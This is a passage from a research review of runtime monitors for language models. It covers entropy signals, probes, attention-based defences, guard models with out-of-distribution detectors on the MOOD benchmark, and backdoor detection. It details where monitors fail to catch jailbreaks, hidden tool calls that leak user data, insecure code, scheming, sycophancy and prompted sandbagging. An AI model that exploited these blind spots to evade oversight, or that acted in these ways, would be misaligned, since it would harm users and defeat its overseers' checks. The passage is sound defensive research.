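Nikolenko's team took harmful prompts from three collections (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and harmless ones from two (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak). They paired each harmful collection with each harmless one, which made six comparisons, and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each. The table gives the mean AUROCs.

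| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, 69% of the way through the layers | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, same layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Average entropy, same layer | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy, last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend is more informative than the level, and that the signal is strongest in the middle layers. The first three rows support these conclusions, but the last row weakens the case. On Llama and Qwen, average entropy at the last layer scored within 0.03 of monotonicity at the 69% layer. An operator can compute this last-layer average from ordinary output probabilities, without the lens. On Gemma, the highest entropy at any single token scored 0.842 at the 69% layer, better than either trend. The figures for average and highest entropy may be slightly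 too high, because they seem to use whichever direction worked better for each score.

The direction of the trend also depends on the model. On Llama and Qwen, entropy fell more consistently along harmful prompts than along harmless ones, but on Gemma it rose more consistently. The researchers estimated the direction for each model from separate data. Although the method involves no training, an operator would therefore need some labeled harmful prompts and might have to estimate the direction again after fine-tuning the model.

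The researchers then switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. The mean AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. These values are below chance, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. Against StrongREJECT on Llama, the AUROC was 0.090. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would then fail on ordinary conversations.

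Nikolenko and colleagues infer that the signal captures how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They don't expect many extra false alarms in practice, because most users make routine requests. That expectation is reasonable for a general assistant, but less so for one that serves a hospital or a security company.

Prompt length might explain part of the result. Entropy tends to fall over the first words of any text as context builds up, then fluctuate around a steadier level. This initial fall would cover most of a ten-token request but little of a 300-token message. A short request could therefore have a strong downward trend whatever it asked for, and its average entropy would differ from that of a long message. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are short requests too, so a length effect would no longer separate them from harmful ones. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain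 the upward trend on Gemma. Testing it would require a comparison with prompt length alone, which the paper leaves to future work along with comparisons with ordinary probes.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured a difference between kinds of text, not the effect of successful jailbreaks. The harmful prompts are mostly direct requests with no jailbreak, and nobody checked how the models answered. The Llama and Gemma checkpoints also appear to be base models, because their names lack the suffix that Meta and Google add to instruction-tuned versions. A base model isn't trained to refuse, so a trend in its entropy can't reflect a conflict between refusing and complying.

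### Attention entropy

Entropy can also describe where a model's attention goes. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much the current token draws on each earlier one. A head's weights add up to 1, so they have an entropy, which dividing by the maximum puts on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = −(1/ln K) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the attention weight a head puts on the i-th of K earlier tokens. H is 0 when the head puts all its weight on one token and 1 when it spreads the weight evenly. H does not measure uncertainty about the next word, since a model can draw on its whole prompt and still be sure what to write.

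Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use attention entropy to control an intervention. Their system records the average attention entropy at one layer while the model reads the end of the prompt. As the model writes, the system checks whether attention has become more diffuse than that baseline and accumulates the result into a control signal, C, between 0 and 1. It then multiplies what the layer adds to the activations by

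ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

With β at 9, the setting used for Llama, the layer works normally when C is 0, contributes nothing when C is 0.11, and has its contribution fully reversed when C is 0.22 or higher.

The researchers tested the system on seven kinds of jailbreak and on 550 harmless prompts that look dangerous. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table compares each model with and without the intervention.

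| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |

On the first three models, the intervention blocked far more attacks and reduced refusals of harmless prompts. On the last two, it increased those refusals. On Qwen3 14B, 15.9% of all attacks succeeded only without the intervention, and 8.6% succeeded only with it. The intervention also lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems, from 86.9% to 84.2% on Llama and from 91.1% to 87.3% on Qwen2.5.

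These results would be good evidence for attention entropy as a warning sign if the control signal rose during attacks. Dang and colleagues tested this by switching off the intervention and using several signals only to raise alarms. They ran 650 jailbreak prompts and the 550 harmless ones through each of the first three models, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of the harmless prompts in the training data. The control signal caught almost no attacks in the direction the intervention uses, but 77% within 32 steps when its direction was aligned with the attacks. Raw attention entropy, with its direction chosen from training examples, caught 75%.

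Attention therefore seems to have become more concentrated during many attacks, rather than more diffuse. If so, the intervention should often have acted more strongly on harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its low refusal rate. Slightly different settings in the monitoring test might explain some of the discrepancy. Still, TERM provides better evidence that reversing a layer's contribution can stop jailbreaks than that attention entropy can detect them. When the researchers let the system weaken the layer's contribution but not reverse it, the defense blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama, barely more than were blocked with no defense.

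The alarm test also included next-token entropy, which caught 4.9% of attacks before the first token and 16% within 32 steps. Recall was much higher in earlier tests of output probabilities, but the harmless prompts here were harder to classify. The test counted every jailbreak prompt as an attack, whether or not it worked. The undefended models blocked 30 to 41% of such attacks, and models usually refuse with little uncertainty, so entropy would probably miss many of the blocked ones.

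As with the entropy trends, the results for attention entropy depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. At the best layers, attention entropy separated harmful requests from grade-school math problems with an AUROC close to 1.0. When harmless instructions replaced the math problems, many layers scored near 0.5 and some scored lower.

### Semantic entropy weighted for safety

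In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapt the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues to detect jailbreaks. They create training labels by clustering a model's responses to each prompt and computing an entropy score that takes safety into account. They then train a small neural network to predict this score from the activations of several layers, taken before the model writes its first token. They estimate that the probe needs a hundredth of the computation of defenses that sample several answers.

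On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Calling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 58%.

How much of this comes from uncertainty? Ordinary semantic entropy would be a poor label for jailbreaks. Ten different stories in response to a harmless request have an entropy of 2.30 nats, while ten answers that all explain how to build the same weapon have an entropy of zero. Weighting for harm has to correct both cases. One simple scheme, given here only as an illustration, multiplies each group's term by a harm weight w:

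score = −Σ w(c) P(c) ln P(c)

If w is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, the stories score zero, as they should. A prompt that the model refuses half the time and obeys half the time scores 0.35. But a jailbreak that always works still scores zero, because ln 1 is zero.

A score can flag that jailbreak only if it rises with harm even when the answers all agree. With such a score, the probe could detect the most reliable jailbreaks, but because of the harm label rather than the entropy. An AUROC of 0.989 for harmful against harmless prompts doesn't show whether the label or the entropy is responsible. A direct test would train the same probe once on plain semantic entropy and once on harm labels alone. The probe trained on harm labels would probably score high, since ordinary probes trained on such labels regularly exceed 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data.

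### Probes that learn surface patterns

That accuracy can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts, using activations at the last token. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. On harmful prompts from other collections, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. With a different training collection, it detected 15% and 8%, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter version detected less than 1% of either.

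A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with most accuracies above 95%. This suggested that the probes might also rely on wording, so the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama 8B probe flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts, even though they were now harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in other sentence patterns, the probe flagged only 4%.

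Dangerous-sounding words had a similar effect. The probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process. Probes on base and instruction-tuned versions did about equally badly on new collections, so safety training in the monitored model made little difference.

The models did, however, contain information about whether a prompt was safe. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly, the models classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts correctly in all four collections tested. Those collections did not include the altered prompts or the questions with alarming words, so direct questioning might also be less accurate on them.

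David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, try to get some of this benefit without a separate run. They append a 29-token instruction to the user's message that asks the model to classify the input, and apply the probe at the end of the instruction. They then remove the instruction from the model's memory so that it doesn't change the answer. They trained probes on several collections and tested each on a collection left out of training. On HarmBench, the instruction raised the AUROC of the Llama 3.1 8B probe from 0.81 to 0.91. The average improvement across nine collections was about 4 points on Llama, 3 on Gemma and less than 1 on Qwen.

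Asking for the labels "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". This makes it unlikely that the probe was responding to threatening words in the instruction. David and Fomin claim only that a request to classify makes the activations easier to separate, not that the probe recognizes harmfulness itself.

Their AUROCs also suggest that the collapse in Wang's experiment is partly due to narrow training data and badly placed thresholds. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show how much a badly placed threshold can matter. Their harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.985 on familiar data and still reached 0.850 on WildJailbreak. But a threshold set on the original harmless prompts caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 25% for an ideal threshold.

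A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it uses. Streaming probes score text token by token, and He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace false alarms in these probes to a few high-scoring tokens, such as the name of a dangerous substance in a harmless question. They train probes to require support from several tokens. In *Before the Last Token*, probes trained on plain requests and applied only to a prompt's last token caught most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks, even though earlier tokens held evidence that the probes could have used.

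### Harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks

Even a perfect harmfulness probe would flag harmful requests that the model refuses as well as those it answers. Luo and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness score can predict which attacks succeed. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts computes their score from the attention from the end of the prompt to a few artificial tokens at a fixed position near its start. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, each both plain and inside a jailbreak template, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

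The templates raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 27%. They also made the requests score as less harmful, and the score's AUROC for telling harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, so the 27 that succeeded mostly scored as less harmful than the 73 that failed.

With a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Among the attacks it let through, the success rate was 35%, up from 27% without a filter. The filter still did better than blocking prompts at random at the same false positive rate, which would have stopped between one and two successful attacks on average.

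A likely reason is that the model's refusals depend on much the same information as the score. The model would then refuse requests that its internal signals mark as harmful, and the attacks that succeed would be those that also receive low scores. This would also explain why the score ranked successes below failures among the plain requests, although only five of those succeeded. Luo and colleagues favor a related hypothesis, that the template weakens the features the score uses and separately changes what governs compliance, but their experiment can't establish the cause.

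Four other internal measures, including one based on the logits of refusal words, showed the same reversal, with AUROCs of 0.145 to 0.248 for attack success on the same requests. Across seven stronger attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, the original score had a pooled AUROC of 0.313. It was close to chance for PAIR (0.48) and on Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests. Llama Guard, applied to the prompts, did no better than chance on the template attacks, with an AUROC of 0.507.

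This result removes one objection to uncertainty signals but leaves the main question open. A signal that doesn't measure harmfulness might still predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, because the theory of modes ties uncertainty to whether the model is undecided rather than to how harmful the request is. The only uncertainty signal in the study was perplexity. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, of which 133 succeeded, its AUROC for predicting success was 0.487, close to the chance level of 0.5.

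The activations do contain information about whether an attack succeeds. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same attention measurements but labeled each prompt by whether the attack had worked. Its AUROC was 0.930 on the template attacks, 0.875 on a type of template left out of training, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, where a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.651. The labels are uncertain, because a second judge, Qwen3 14B, classified only 14 of the 27 successes as successful. They are also specific to the model. The same 100 template attacks succeeded 27% of the time on Llama, 70% on Mistral and 10% on Qwen, so an operator would have to collect and label answers from the model it runs.

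## Tests on kinds of failure the monitor never saw in training

Luo and colleagues' classifier could predict which attacks would succeed because it had learned from examples of successful attacks. An operator can't collect such examples for a failure that nobody has foreseen. OOD detectors should be most useful for unforeseen failures, since they need only examples of normal conversations. Feng and colleagues compared them with guard models on the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark.

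### A restricted training set

Existing guard models are hard to test fairly on new kinds of failure because their developers trained them on large safety datasets. If one catches an unusual jailbreak, it may have generalized, or its training data may have contained something similar.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a set of conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. The failures left in the training set are familiar ones. In one example from the matching test set, a user asks which countries have less intelligent people, and the assistant names countries with low average IQ scores.

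To check the separation between training and test data, the researchers used a language model to search samples of the data for each test set's defining property. For six of the failures, 0.3 to 2.9% of the guard's training conversations matched, and for the seventh, 7.8% did. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge model. In the test sets themselves, 93 to 100% of conversations matched. The training and test data overlapped in length and reading level, so a monitor couldn't succeed by measuring length alone.

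A guard trained this way has learned less than a commercial one, so its recall can't be used to estimate how well a commercial guard would do. The benchmark is more useful for comparing methods trained on the same data.

### Seven kinds of failure

| Failure | Example or description | Unusual part |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user hides a harmful request in a cipher, and the assistant answers | Prompt |
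| Deception about missing tools | Asked to order a pizza, the assistant calls a mortgage calculator | Response |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's data to someone and doesn't mention it | Response |
| Insecure code | The assistant completes a web app with a database query that attackers can exploit | Response |
| Scheming | The assistant plans to endanger the user, then gives friendly advice to walk along the road shoulder | Response |
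| Extreme sycophancy | A user claims 13 murders, and the assistant praises the user's dedication | Response |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user toward self-damaging behavior | Response |

The playlist conversation is from the missing-tools set, which also covers false reports after a tool error. A monitor that scored only the user's message would help little outside the jailbreak set, because most of the requests in the other examples are ordinary.

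Some of the conversations may not be failures. In the published jailbreak example, the user asks in code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant only describes what such a system contains. Under the rule for missing tools, any conversation in which a tool call returns an error also qualifies, even if the assistant reports the error honestly. The audit is therefore better evidence that the conversations are unusual than that they all depart from intended behavior.

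### How the monitors work

Feng and colleagues compared the guard model described earlier with a guard ensemble of five such models, which uses the highest of their scores. The hope is that the five will disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, so that at least one gives it a high score.

Their perplexity detector, the separate model trained only on safe conversations, averages over every token, including those in the user's messages.

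The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's own activations. Feng and colleagues ran the safe training conversations through the guard and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token. They then computed the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations h, the distance is

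D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose there are just two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation 5 units from the average in the first activation has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, but one 5 units away in the second has a distance of only 0.5. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how far 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts lay from the safe average. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance, which lacks this scaling.

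Feng and colleagues also tried a model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not on any safety dataset. In one prompt, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well a conversation complies with a written set of rules. In another, they asked how certain it was about whether the conversation was aligned. The stated uncertainty is that of the monitor judging a finished transcript, not of the assistant that wrote the replies.

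To combine a guard with an OOD detector, they add the scores:

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. With a λ of 0.1, a conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 90 would get a combined score of 10, and one with a guard score of 3 and a distance of 60 would get 9. A very unusual conversation can therefore outrank one with a higher guard score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven new failures didn't affect the choice.

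### Average recall

The table gives results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The published averages cover eight test sets, including the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard catches 90.8%. The last column leaves those conversations out.

| Method | Published average recall | Average over the seven new failures |
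|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Guard ensemble | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| Stated uncertainty alone | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 34.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 39.2% |

Both out-of-distribution detectors helped, and Mahalanobis distance helped more. The ensemble didn't help because its five members gave highly correlated scores, so there was little disagreement to use.

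Stated uncertainty was a poor monitor on its own, and it caught nothing with three of the six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. The model's ratings of alignment had the same problem, which they attribute to the threshold. The model occasionally rated a safe conversation very badly, so if the threshold was set where few safe conversations crossed it, most unsafe ones didn't cross it either. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms across 22 language models used as monitors, so the difficulty is not limited to small models.

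The benefit of OOD detection also depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Feng and colleagues varied the false positive rate in a separate analysis, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from those above. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. Departures are rare in real traffic, so an operator would usually want a rate below 0.5%, where the trend suggests the benefit may be even smaller.

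The choice of activations may slightly inflate the Mahalanobis result. Feng and colleagues compared six versions of the detector, which took activations from either the guard or the pretrained model and combined them across tokens in different ways. The version in the table added 6.0 points to the guard's average, while the other five added between 0.5 and 1.8. The reported comparison uses the new failures themselves. It makes sense that the version in the table did best, because training concentrates the guard's information about safety in the last token, but an operator who had to choose without seeing the failures might have picked another.

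### Which failures the detectors catch

| Failure | Guard | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
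| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The averages combine two groups of failures with very different results. The guard already caught a good share of the jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behavior, and OOD detection caught more. On the two kinds of tool deception and on insecure code, every combination in the table missed more than 90% of failures. The best result on any of these three sets was 14.7% for hidden tool calls, by the instruction-following model that rated conversations against written rules.

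Perplexity fails on tool deception because it averages over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of a few improbable ones. Feng and colleagues plotted the perplexity of each token in two conversations. In the sycophantic one, improbable words of praise appear throughout the reply. In the other, about pizza, very few tokens stand out, although the call to a mortgage calculator makes no sense. Scoring short blocks of text, as windowed perplexity does for jailbreaks, might reduce the dilution, but MOOD includes no such detector.

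Adding perplexity to the guard's score lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. This can happen because the combined score needs a new threshold. If ordinary safe chats have higher perplexity than function calls, whose syntax is predictable, those chats rank above the tool conversations, and the new threshold is too high to flag the few tool conversations that the guard caught on its own.

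Mahalanobis distance depends on what the guard has learned to represent. When Feng and colleagues reduced the activations of their largest Qwen guard to two dimensions, the familiar conversations lay mainly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, and the distance improved recall relatively little for them. Tool deception and insecure code lay far from the line, and recall rose by a much larger factor, but it started so low that the gain was still very small. For insecure code, that guard's recall rose from zero to 3.2%.

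The researchers suspect that the guard's activations lose distinctions that were irrelevant in training, much as a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks does not need features that identify dogs. A guard that was never trained to distinguish safe code from unsafe code may produce nearly the same activations for both, in which case no distance computed from those activations can separate safe code from unsafe code.

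Ganguly and colleagues found a similar limit with text embeddings. They treated the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as normal and the rejected ones as abnormal, and no method they tried did significantly better than chance. The preferred replies also contained toxic text, and the two groups were nearly identical in the embeddings. They recommend using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for clear outliers and a model that reasons about intent for the rest.

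### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. To test unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds unchanged.

| Method | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
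| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis monitor correctly flagged Swahili inputs as out-of-distribution, since its training data contained almost no Swahili, but it was wrong about the model's behavior nearly every time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues more generally that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject a model's wrong outputs, not by whether they detect unfamiliar inputs.

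Some published results look better only because they lack this test. Ganguly and colleagues trained a detector on safe English text and report an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But they took the safe examples for every benchmark from their own collection of safe text, so a detector that flagged all non-English text would also have scored well on the other 13 languages. The experiment didn't measure how often their detector would flag harmless questions in a language such as Turkish.

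Feng and colleagues reply that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples are enough because the distance is divided by the standard deviation of the training data, which a few extreme examples can raise sharply. Suppose 10,000 training conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in the direction that separates Swahili from English, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units from the mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the standard deviation to about 2.4, so the distance of the next one falls from 50 to about 20.

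The reply is convincing for a large, recurring group of users. If 1% of a million safe conversations were in Swahili, the monitor would at first flag 9,840 of those 10,000, about as many as it would flag in the other 990,000. Afterward it would flag 760. Swahili users would still get false alarms at more than seven times the normal rate, though more examples might lower it further.

The reply is weaker for rare oddities. A public assistant receives dozens of languages, file formats, dialects and private abbreviations, and someone has to notice each one and confirm that it is harmless before adding it. A format that appears only a few times may never be noticed or checked.

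The 20 examples shorten the distance for everything in the Swahili direction, including harmful requests. The guard would then have to catch those requests without help from the distance measure, and its 0% false positive rate may mean only that it gives low scores to anything in Swahili. MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them.

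*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) partly solves this by also training its guard on the jailbreaks it detects. To find them, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar only if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. A harmful Swahili request could in principle become a labeled example instead of blending in with the safe ones, but someone, or another model, would still have to identify which flagged prompts are jailbreaks.

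### Larger models

Feng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The table shows the published averages, which also include kinds of failure the monitor saw in training.

| Base model | Guard | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
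| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

With Qwen, the smallest guard with both detectors did slightly better (36.7%) than the largest guard alone (36.0%), which has about 20 times as many parameters. Feng and colleagues emphasize this result, but it doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest guard reached 34.8% with both detectors and the largest reached 40.4% alone.

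They also expect performance to keep improving as models get larger. The results for guards alone support this in both families. For guards with OOD detectors, performance fell between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, which the researchers think may be due to using the same training settings for every size. Larger models didn't solve the hardest cases in either family. On insecure code, the 27- and 32-billion-parameter guards caught nothing without a detector.

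### More varied training

A developer could instead train the guard on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalizes to new ones. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding some of the seven failure sets to the training data and testing the guard on a set they had left out.

One of the added sets might happen to resemble the test set, so for each test set they trained six guards, each with one of the other sets added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They compared this with a single guard trained on all six sets together. The single guard should catch more if variety itself helps.

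| Failure left out of training (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

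The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls and about the same or worse on most other sets. The gain on scheming appeared in all six base models, but the gain on hidden tool calls disappeared in the two larger Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some failures and that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

The comparison makes it harder for the single guard to match the six guards' recall. Each of the six has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%.

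Guards trained on six of the seven kinds of failure caught an average of 51.8% of cases of the kind left out, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD detectors. The more varied training gave the higher average with all six base models. OOD detection was still slightly better on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling behavior with Gemma 2 9B, so the two approaches might work well together, but Feng and colleagues didn't test a varied guard with an OOD detector. Some of the varied guard's advantage comes from similarity between the sets. Adding only the hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, and an unforeseen failure may not resemble anything in the training data that closely.

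Behavioral classifiers generalize more easily when only the subject or the setting is new. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes tests of a prompt classifier on risk topics missing from its training data. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where the classifier labeled 62.2% of unsafe prompts correctly. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained probes for five kinds of misaligned behavior and report an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar benchmarks, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations. That is about as good as a strong language model acting as judge. A prompt about a new crime still resembles other requests for help with crimes, and deception in a new setting is still deception. Generalizing is harder between failures such as insecure code and a list of national IQ scores, which have little in common except that the developer wants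 neither.

### The monitored model's own signals

Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance in MOOD measure how unfamiliar a conversation is to a separate monitor. Feng and colleagues did not test the token entropy or semantic entropy of the model that wrote the replies. A transcript doesn't include the model's token probabilities, so such a test would need access to the model that misbehaved, and preferably many runs of it.

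Mahalanobis distance can also use the monitored model's own activations. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how much the activations at the last token of the prompt change from each layer to the next:

δ⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾

The method compares each change with its average and spread over 200 clean examples, which gives one distance per layer, and then combines these distances into a single score. A prompt that redirects the model should cause an abnormal jump at some layer, though the layer may differ between attacks. The method requires no examples of attacks and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

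On four open models, the detector flagged 92 to 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, and every instruction to switch tasks that the researchers planted in emails or coding questions. It also flagged 27 to 92% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, which safety-trained models usually refuse. Its threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 12 to 16% in the main tests, which used models with planted triggers. MOOD's thresholds allow 1% false alarms, so the recall figures aren't comparable. Because the detector stops at the end of the prompt, it can't examine a false report or an insecure query the model hasn't written yet.

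Detectors of this kind can also be unreliable from one model to the next. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many internal features and scoring rules. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) comes closest to testing token entropy on new material. It estimates the quality of a model's answers from the entropy of their tokens and tests the estimates on categories of conversation left out of training. Across nine models, how well the estimates agreed with a judge model's scores depended strongly on which model wrote the answers. Answer length added little information beyond entropy, raising the correlation by at most 0.05. But the scores measure quality rather than whether the model behaved as intended, so such a judge might give a high score to a well-written reply that conceals a tool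 call.

Disagreement among sampled answers has a different problem with sycophancy, one of MOOD's seven failures. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) samples a model's answers to a question before any pushback and computes their entropy, to separate a model that gives way because it was unsure from one that abandons an answer it was sure of. If nine of ten samples agree, the entropy is at most 0.33 nats, and a model that then adopts the user's wrong answer is being sycophantic. By this definition, the clearest cases of sycophancy start with low entropy, so an alarm for high entropy before the pushback would tend to flag models that gave way because they were unsure.

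Entropy can also fall because of the misbehavior itself. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines a model told to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test. The entropy of its chosen answer positions, computed over many questions, fell from 0.972 to 0.681 because the model favored certain positions regardless of the answers' content. Measuring this takes little computation and no access to probabilities, but the experiment covers only one model and one prompt. A model that picked wrong answers based on their content would not show this pattern.

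## Experiments on hidden triggers, reward hacking and deception

In theory, a model should show little indecision when training has firmly taught it to misbehave. Hidden triggers are the clearest test of this. An attacker who can tamper with training data may add examples that pair a trigger, such as a rare word, with a harmful output. The model then has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until the trigger appears. It is harder to predict how much indecision will accompany deception or reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), because a model's reasoning may go back and forth before it commits to either.

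### Hidden triggers

The idea that too much certainty can reveal a backdoor comes from work on image classifiers. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data that included 600 images with a small square in the corner, all labeled 7. The classifier then read 99.86% of digits with the square as a 7 and classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly.

To detect the trigger, STRIP blends the incoming image with several others and runs the classifier on each blend. The prediction for a clean 8 changes from one blend to the next, but the prediction for an 8 with the square is always 7, because the square determines the answer whatever else is in the picture. STRIP therefore flags an image when the entropy of its predictions is unusually low. Across three collections of images, with thresholds set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1%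 of the images with triggers overall.

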